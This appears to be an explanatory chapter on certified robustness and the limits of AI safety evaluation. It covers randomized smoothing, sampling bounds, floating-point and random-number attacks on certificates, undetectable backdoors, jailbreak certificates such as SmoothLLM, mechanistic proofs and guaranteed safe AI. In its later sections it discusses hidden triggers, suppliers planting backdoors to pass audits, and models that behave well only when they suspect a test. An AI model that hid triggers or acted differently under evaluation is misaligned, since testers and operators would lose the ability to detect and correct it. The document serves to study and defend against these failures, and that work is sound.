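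On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier has much higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz network. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 64% for the smoothed classifier has a margin of error of about ten points, but even the low end is more than twice the Lipschitz figure. Much of the difference is in ordinary accuracy, which was 79% for the smoothed classifier and 41.0% for the Lipschitz network trained for the same radius. Lipschitz networks may still narrow the gap somewhat. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the layers four times as wide, with no sign of leveling off.

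Smoothing keeps its lead, but it takes far more computation at inference than a Lipschitz network, which needs only one run per image. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran about 10,000 noisy copies of each image through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and then through the classifier, and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

The smoothing results also use no knowledge of the classifier's structure. At a radius of 2.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images in 2019, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40% with the same formula. The improvement came from base classifiers and denoisers that handle noise better, which raises p. So far, being able to use any network as f has helped more on large images than the tighter bounds available for networks with a restricted design.

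## What does a computed certificate guarantee for a classifier in use?

The theorems so far assume that the top-class probability p is known, but for a neural network the certifier can only estimate it by running the network on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The computer she uses rounds its numbers and draws the noise from an imperfect random number generator. Each of these limitations adds a condition to the guarantee. The operator who receives the radius also has to know which attacks it covers.

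### Estimating p from samples

Cohen and colleagues estimate p in two stages. They first run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common answer, say "cat". They then run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and compute a lower bound on p from the number that return "cat". If the bound is above one half, they report "cat" and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise they abstain. This is still the usual procedure. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, the image fingerprints that online services use to recognize known pictures.

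The second stage has to use fresh copies because the class that wins a small vote often wins partly by luck. If ten classes each had a probability of 0.1, one of them would probably still get well over 10 of the first 100 answers, and counting those answers again would overstate its probability. A wrong guess in the first stage does little harm, because if "cat" isn't the most common class, its probability can't be above one half, and the certifier almost always abstains.

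The lower bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n copies return "cat", the bound is the value q that solves

P(at least k of n copies return "cat", if p = q) = α,

where α is the failure probability, usually 0.001. For example, if 90 of 100 copies return "cat", the bound is 0.775. If p were 0.775, a count of 90 or more would occur only once in 1,000 attempts, and for any lower p it would be rarer still.

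If all n copies return "cat", the equation becomes qⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, this limits the radius to at most 3.81σ for n = 100,000 and 2.46σ for n = 1,000. The table shows the effect for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Bound on p if 90% return "cat" | Certified radius | Bound on p if all return "cat" | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
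| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

With 100,000 copies, sampling barely reduces the certified radius at p = 0.9, where the exact radius is 0.64, but it reduces the radius much more when p is close to 1. A classifier that returns "cat" everywhere has an unlimited true radius, but its certified radius can't exceed the value in the last column. This maximum grows slowly with more samples. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous answers, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

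The ceiling can also make certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was correct and certified on 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 and on none at 2.0, which is just above the ceiling.

### What the failure probability covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given input, their procedure returns a false certificate with probability at most α. The only randomness is the noise that the certifier draws.

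The share of false certificates among those issued can therefore exceed α. Suppose f returns "cat" and "dog" with probability one half each at every input. The procedure then abstains at least 99.9% of the time, but every radius it does return is unfounded.

α also applies to one input at a time. If the certifier runs the procedure on 50,000 images, up to 50 false certificates are to be expected. To make all of them hold together with probability 99.9%, she can divide α by 50,000. This costs surprisingly little, because the ceiling for 100,000 samples falls only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ.

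Certified accuracy needs a similar correction, since a few of the certificates behind it may be false. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Their formula gives a lower limit of 48% for this figure, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of those 500 images adds a larger uncertainty, about four percentage points either way.

Finally, α applies only to a single run. Someone who reruns the procedure with fresh noise until a doubtful image is certified could have a 63% chance of obtaining a false certificate within 1,000 attempts.

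### What the running system returns

A running system can't compute g exactly either, so it takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. In Cohen and colleagues' version, it returns the winning class only if the lead over the runner-up is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is again at most α.

Answering takes far fewer sampled copies of an image than certifying does. On ImageNet, an answer with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that g labeled incorrectly anyway.

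An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's answer but may be able to make the system abstain. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the worst-case classifier has a certified radius of 0.64. With two classes and 100 copies, the system answers "cat" only if "cat" gets at least 67 votes. At a shift of 0.4, "cat" has a probability of 0.685, so the system abstains about a third of the time. At a shift of 0.6, the probability is 0.53, and the system abstains more than 99% of the time.

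If abstaining would be harmful, the operator can compute a radius within which p stays well above one half. In this example, requiring p to stay above 0.75 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.30.

### Rounding errors and random numbers

The proof of the certified radius assumes real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. When a program adds noise to a pixel value, rounding limits the possible results to certain numbers, which depend partly on the original value. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows that a base classifier can use this dependence to recognize the original image despite the noise. The sets of noisy copies of two nearby images then hardly overlap, although the proof relies on their overlap.

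The paper constructs a classifier that gets a certified radius of 1.26 at one input, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at a distance of 0.82. Another constructed classifier sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes each. On 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy is 100% at a radius of 3, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

These classifiers are artificial. For an ordinary network with σ = 0.12, the standard procedure and a repaired one both gave a certified accuracy of 77.8% at a radius of 0.25. But a black-box certifier can't rule out an artificial classifier. According to the paper, a dishonest supplier could hide one inside a normal network to pass an audit, much as some carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests.

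The repair relies on image files storing brightness in whole steps. The certifier rounds each noisy image to whole steps before f receives it. Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, it also holds for "round, then apply f". She then draws the rounded values directly, using probabilities computed to high precision, which avoids inexact addition. If she reuses one set of noise for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Each certificate remains valid individually, but one unlucky set of noise could make many of them false together.

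Certificates from methods that don't use smoothing can also fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. Its defense carries a lower and an upper bound through every calculation, so rounding can only shrink the reported radius.

A computer's result can also depend on the order in which it adds numbers, which varies with the hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior depends on such details. Every white-box verifier they tested missed the altered behavior because it analyzed the ideal network instead of the program in use. A smoothing certificate avoids this problem because it is based on the program's actual answers, as long as the operator runs the same program on the same kind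 of system. The measured p may no longer apply on different hardware.

The noise must also follow the distribution that the theorem assumes. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studies an attacker who tampers with the random number generator. If the noise varies too little, f's answers can agree more often, which inflates p and the radius. In tests on CIFAR-10, the most effective tampering more than doubled the radius for 18% of images, and in the most extreme case it multiplied the radius by 81. The generator still passed NIST's standard tests of randomness. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidelines, which were designed for cryptography. The repair for rounding errors doesn't help here, because it also needs fair random bits.

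### Guarantees averaged over inputs

At 110 seconds per image, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Several groups tried to reduce this time in 2026. Two of them used conformal calibration, a statistical technique that limits an average error rate by checking a model on held-out examples.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a proxy that uses a single noisy copy of each input. The proxy approves the input if f's score on that copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images. An attacker can't change the answer on images that pass the full certificate, so only approvals of the remaining images count as possible errors. They then choose the lowest threshold at which such approvals are rare enough.

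False approvals must be rare enough on clean images to allow for attacks, which may also make approval more likely. With σ = 0.5, the standard smoothing bound implies that the false approval rate on clean images must be at most 2.7% to stay below 5% under shifts of up to 0.14. For shifts of up to 0.75, the limit is 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish a rate that low.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the full certificate covered 70% of images and the proxy covered 56%. The proxy ran the network 51 times per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs were used to choose the label. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

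The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs, while the standard certificate's is pointwise, meaning it holds at each input separately. Suppose 1,000 photographs of road signs include 30 stop signs, and an attacker can change the smoothed classifier's answer on all 30. A proxy that wrongly approves all 30 and makes no other mistakes has a false-approval rate of 3%, within its 5% limit. Under a pointwise guarantee with α = 0.001, each of the 30 has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate.

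An attacker who can choose which inputs to target will choose the stop signs. Rerunning the proxy with fresh noise may not help, because it can wrongly approve the same sign almost every time. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate a limited rate of errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

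In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how f would vote on its noisy copies. The surrogate sometimes overestimates p, so they subtract a fixed amount, chosen on held-out images, from its prediction before computing the radius. On CIFAR-10, 70.3% of images were correctly classified and had a positive certified radius, compared with 70.9% for sampling. Including training, the surrogate takes less computation than sampling 10,000 copies per image after about 50,000 images.

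That comparison allowed both methods a 25% failure probability, far above the usual 0.1%. The limit applies to each input for sampling but only to the average over inputs for the surrogate, so the surrogate's radius could be wrong on every image of some rare kind.

Park and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out ones, but an attacked image may not. In addition, the certificate applies to g, while the system returns the surrogate's answer. Even if g returns "cat" throughout the certified ball, the surrogate may return "dog" for an attacked image inside it.

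*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates most of the network by a linear function near x and calculates how noise would affect the network's scores. It then draws samples from the approximate distribution, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. The Clopper–Pearson step covers only the error from drawing those samples, so the radius also depends on how good the approximation is, although the paper describes the formal guarantee as preserved. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 27.7. The method also needs access to the network's internals.

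### Certified robustness and security

Even if the certifier avoids all these problems and the certificate is true, Cullen and colleagues argue that it may do little for security. A certificate does not show that the answer is right or whether someone has already attacked the input.

For example, an attacker shifts a photograph of a cat by 2.0, so that f returns "dog" on 90% of noisy copies of the altered photograph. With σ = 0.5, the altered photograph gets a certified radius of 0.64. The certificate is correct, since g returns "dog" everywhere within that distance of the altered photograph, but the original photograph lies outside it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on.

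If the operator knows a limit on the attack, a certificate can still show that the attack did not change the answer. Suppose the attacker can shift an image by at most 0.5. The original must then lie within 0.5 of the received image, so a certified radius of 0.64 around the received image includes the original, and g gives both the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate, in which the operator accepts answers certified at the attacker's limit and abstains on the rest. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for such an attacker. The answer can still be wrong, but only if g also gets the original wrong.

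The certificate can't show that real attackers will stay within the limit, and many have no reason to. If an ImageNet-size picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel reverses nearly every pixel. That is an ℓ2 change of about 388, while the certified radii in the experiments above are mostly below 4. Certificates for small ℓp changes therefore don't cover most shifts and rotations, nor do they cover tampering with the training data or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues add that a certified radius is hard to interpret. A radius of 2 might contain many other genuine images from one dataset and none from another.

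Certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search. Dahiya and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Cullen and colleagues searched only beyond the certified radius and found adversarial examples more successfully than previous methods. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues agree that certificates can improve security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make operators complacent about other defenses. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising. Someone who argues that a partial guarantee is better than none would disagree with them about how to present certificates, not about the mathematics. An operator can avoid much of this complacency by stating exactly what the certificate covers.

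### A claim for one certified image

Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph return "cat", with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The certifier could then write:

> The system received this image, resized it, and scaled its brightness values to between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier built from this version of the network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 returns "cat" for the resulting image and for every image less than 0.63 away from it in ℓ2 distance. This result comes from a single run of the sampling procedure, which had at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate for this image if the arithmetic was sound and the random bits were fair.

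Each part of the claim is needed:

- **"For this image, as the system received it, resized, and scaled":** The radius applies to the numbers to which the system adds noise, so the same change to the original file may have a different length. The scale matters too, because 0.63 becomes 161 if brightness runs from 0 to 255.
- **"The smoothed classifier built from this version of the network":** The original network may change its answer much closer to the image. Retraining the network or choosing another σ requires a new certificate.
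- **"Returns 'cat'":** The claim is about the classifier's answer. "This is a cat" would need separate evidence, such as accuracy on labeled photographs and a reason to believe that nobody had altered this one by more than 0.63.
- **"For every image at an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.63":** This includes changes that no one has tried, however clever the attacker. Beyond 0.63 the answer may or may not change.
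- **"A single run":** The certifier must not have repeated the procedure and kept the largest radius.
- **"If the arithmetic was sound and the random bits were fair":** She can meet the first condition with the discrete sampling described above. For the second she has to trust the source of her random numbers.
- **"At most a 0.1% chance":** This describes how often the procedure fails over repeated draws of noise. It is not the probability that an attack will succeed, which also depends on whether the attacker stays within the radius.

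## Can black-box testing show that a general AI model is safe?

Black-box tests can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on inputs like the ones tested. Without further knowledge of the model, they can't show that it is safe on other inputs. Certificates for image classifiers avoid this problem by adding noise and covering only small changes to one image. This approach doesn't help much with a chatbot or a coding agent, because a dangerous request may not be close to any tested request, and changing one word can change the right answer.

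For example, suppose a coding assistant writes sound code except when a request mentions one particular company, in which case it inserts a security flaw. No radius describes this failure, so the tester instead wants to know the model's risk, meaning the average harm per use after release.

### Rare triggers and random tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on how well a tester can estimate that risk. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on inputs containing a trigger, such as the company's name. Let ε be the probability that a random test contains the trigger, and δ the probability that an input contains it after release. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger. If the tester draws m random tests, then whatever method she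 uses, her expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that none of the tests contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and the tester runs 100,000 tests. Suppose also that every input after release contains the trigger, and that L = 1. The safe model has a risk of 0 and the unsafe model has a risk of 1. The probability that no test contains the trigger is 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.226. Srivastava also gives a simpler lower bound of 5/24 (about 0.21), which holds for these values of δ and L whenever mε is at most 1/6.

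A direct argument gives a lower bound about twice as large. If the tests miss the trigger, both models produce the same record, so the tester reports the same risk r for both. Her error is r for the safe model and 1 − r for the unsafe one, which averages 0.5. The tests miss the trigger with probability 0.905, so her expected error for at least one of the models is at least 0.905 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45. If she reported 0.5 without running any tests, her error would be 0.5 for either model, only slightly more than this bound.

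A tester needs about 3 million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Even then, she has to recognize the security flaw when it appears.

A trigger that is rare in testing matters much less if it is equally rare in use. The unsafe model's risk would then be one in a million, so a tester who reported zero would be almost exactly right, though even that risk may be too much if a single failure could be catastrophic. The error is large when the trigger is rare in tests but common after release, which can happen even if no one hides anything. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

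When tests resemble real use, they support a statistical guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is somewhat optimistic, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car needs to drive about 3 million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the result may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

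### Testers who choose their questions

Skilled testers choose their questions based on earlier answers. Srivastava proves a limit for them too:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.0000002, so the theorem does not rule out that such a tester can estimate the risk almost perfectly. The limit is so low because Srivastava constructs the unsafe models by fixing the inputs that the model will receive after release and then scattering the trigger at random over all possible inputs. On average, the trigger is then as rare after release as in testing, so the unsafe model's risk is only about one in a million.

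The limit is much stronger if use after release can concentrate on the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a random 128-bit password, and someone who knows it includes it in every request after release. A tester who makes a billion queries, chosen however she likes, finds the password with probability about 3 in 10³⁰. If she doesn't find it, she sees the same responses as she would from a safe model, so her expected error is again about one half for at least one of the two models. This is the unqueried-point argument from the first section, and it needs no cryptography.

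Srivastava gets a similarly large gap from a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. The model misbehaves when applying the function to one part of the input gives the other part. Random test inputs almost never match in this way, but someone who has the secret can produce matching inputs whenever they want. The proof assumes that such functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. It also requires that the tester can't compute the function, because otherwise she could choose one part of the input, compute the other and make the model misbehave.

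These limits all apply to the worst case. They show that a model can pass every test and still have a trigger, but not that trained models usually have one. A tester can also do far better when she knows what to look for. For example, she can test the car in snow once she has thought of snow as a possible problem.

### What a probe of the model's internals adds

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for white-box testers, who can use a probe. A probe is a program that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs containing the trigger. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. To estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, his formula calls for about 62,000 inputs from real use and another 62,000 from the test distribution.

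But the black-box testers in the earlier theorems had no inputs from real use. If they had some and could score the model's answers, they could get the same precision by averaging the harm over about 740 inputs. The theorem also assumes that the white-box tester has a reliable probe for a trigger that perhaps nobody has seen yet, and it doesn't show how to get such a probe.

The proof also contains an error. Suppose one input in ten contains the trigger, the harm is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others, and the probe is again right 90% of the time. Srivastava's formula for the average harm on trigger inputs then gives 0.56 instead of 1. The corrected formula divides by the trigger's frequency, so the tester needs more samples when the trigger is rarer. Access to the internals may well help in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that such access removes the problem of rare triggers.

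### Backdoors that inspection can miss

An inspector could find a password written into a model's parameters. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that an inspector can't find. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a key change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company could tell paying customers how to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

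Their first result applies to every classifier and relies on digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If secure signatures exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An inspector might notice that the model checks signatures but still couldn't produce one.

Their second result applies even when inspectors can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. For certain simple networks, the supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while still running the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

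*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this second result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box concealment to a broader class of networks and to language models, but their method needs a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep networks and a stronger form of concealment, which holds however much computing power the inspector has.

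These results also limit robustness certificates. Suppose a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, but a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example nearby. An efficient certifier can't tell the backdoored networks from the clean ones, so if it is sound and rejects the backdoored networks, it must also reject nearly all the clean ones.

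Randomized smoothing avoids this because it certifies the smoothed classifier g instead of f. Goldwasser and colleagues propose it as a partial remedy, but it works only if the operator knows a limit on how much the backdoor changes the input. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

Another option is to verify the training run, including the source of its random numbers, although this is harder when the supplier also provides the expertise and chooses the method. Training the delivered network a little further may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that it still computes the same function but standard training no longer changes it.

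### Certificates for language models

The certificates in the earlier sections rely on adding Gaussian noise to numerical inputs, but there is no obvious way to add it to the words in a language model's prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead removes random parts of the prompt and leaves the fixed template around it intact. It aims to certify resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

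In the simplest scheme of this kind, each noisy copy of a 200-word prompt keeps 20 randomly chosen words. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the copies. If an attacker replaces four words, 35% of the copies contain at least one replaced word. The model's responses to the other copies can't change, so it still refuses at least 55% of all copies, which guarantees a majority for refusal. With five replaced words, the bound falls to 49% and the certificate fails. This is the same calculation as for intercepted messages in a graph, and it holds for every model. But the model has to recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its words, and an attacker who rewrites the whole request is far outside the certified range.

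SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it requires no retraining and can make a model up to 20 times more robust with a single extra query.

Its certificate is much weaker than those for images because it assumes that changing at least k characters always makes a jailbreak fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this is rarely true. In tests of two kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with at least some given probability after k changes, and estimates that probability from data.

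If a jailbreak works on 20% of the altered copies and the system follows the majority of ten copies, the jailbreak succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a new jailbreak that works on 60% of the altered copies would succeed 63% of the time. Unlike the certificates for images, SmoothLLM's cover only attacks that behave like the ones already measured.

### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

Another approach is to work out how a network computes its answers and use that understanding in a proof. This requires full access to the network, but the proof can cover all inputs instead of only those near one example. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 very small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest.

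They found that the networks solve the task in two steps. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest number dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Gross and colleagues compared testing every input with shorter proofs that rely on the explanation. For instance, they proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four, so those don't need to be tested. The table shows the average results for the 151 networks.

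| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs establish less because they assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The cruder method in the last row takes the worst case of each part separately, even when no single input produces both worst cases. Interval bound propagation gives loose bounds for the same reason.

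Such losses compound in larger networks. Ten independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10 if nobody knows how the errors combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, the proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't build up.

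Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful proofs for networks that do modular addition and related algebra, but the need to write these proofs by hand is the main obstacle to handling larger models. The paper explores a possible solution, using a second network to break a model's internal activity into simpler features, but leaves a formal proof to future work. AI systems could write the proofs instead, although compounding errors would remain a problem.

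Other projects apply to larger models but prove less. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a set of prompts to extract a simplified mechanism, with a certificate, for each block of layers in a trained transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about attention, such as which words receive the most weight, for all inputs within a limited distance of one example. Neither proves that a whole model behaves safely on every input.

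### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out entirely.

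Some versions require no proof about the AI model itself. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a power grid, and the operator accepts the controller only with a proof that it keeps the grid stable. One possible proof is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number that falls over time until the grid settles, as a pendulum's energy does under friction. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so the AI searches for it and a small, trusted program checks the result. If a hidden trigger makes the AI design an unstable controller, no valid proof exists and the operator rejects the design. This avoids the limits on testing, but only for properties that someone can state formally and only if the world model is accurate enough.

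Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects to both conditions in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. He also thinks a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

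Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Perseverance rover's Mars landing as an example. Engineers formally verified the landing software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one estimate, software faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson argues that proofs about the most serious AI threats would require models of human bodies and minds that are far beyond current science.

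Defenders reply that critics have exaggerated the proposal. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that it doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Another commenter argues that, for a DNA synthesizer, it's enough to prove that the machine can't make certain known pathogens, without simulating the human body. Nora Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

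The world model can be simple if it errs on the side of caution. For a robot arm, it might allow for a person standing anywhere within reach, without predicting where. The disagreement is largely about how widely this approach applies. A proof that an AI won't manipulate people would seem to need a similarly cautious model of human psychology, and a commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could construct one. Proofs about software and machines with well-understood physics avoid that problem, so they are much more plausible than a proof that a general chatbot is safe.

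Safeguarded AI, a project at the UK research agency ARIA that pursues the idea, has moved in that direction. It had planned to fund specialized AI systems that would use its verification tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained that this work no longer seemed worthwhile because general models were improving so quickly.

By May 2026, the agency had moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools themselves, Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*. The program's original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann, now its director, thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the program is focusing first on cybersecurity. Verified software has a good record there. In an earlier US military program, it withstood sustained attacks by professional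 testers, including attacks on a helicopter. The UK program is due to end in late 2027. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of the AI models themselves.

### Tests in practice

Companies judge their most capable general models mainly by testing them, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such tests can miss a lot. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

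A model may also be able to tell when someone is testing it. Srivastava cites earlier work suggesting that some models can, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests then have trouble ruling out a system that behaves well only during evaluation. Such a system would misbehave when it detected no signs of a test, a condition that is rare in testing and common in real use, like the trigger in Srivastava's theorem.

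Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios without seeing a failure. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, she can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such scenarios is below 0.3%. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 950 of the scenarios, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it doesn't. At the same confidence level, the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases is about 6%.

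Evaluators with access inside a company can also examine a model's parameters, training and monitoring systems, which may reveal problems that no query would. This still doesn't prove that the model is safe, because evaluators see only some of its behavior, and even full inspection can miss a well-hidden backdoor.
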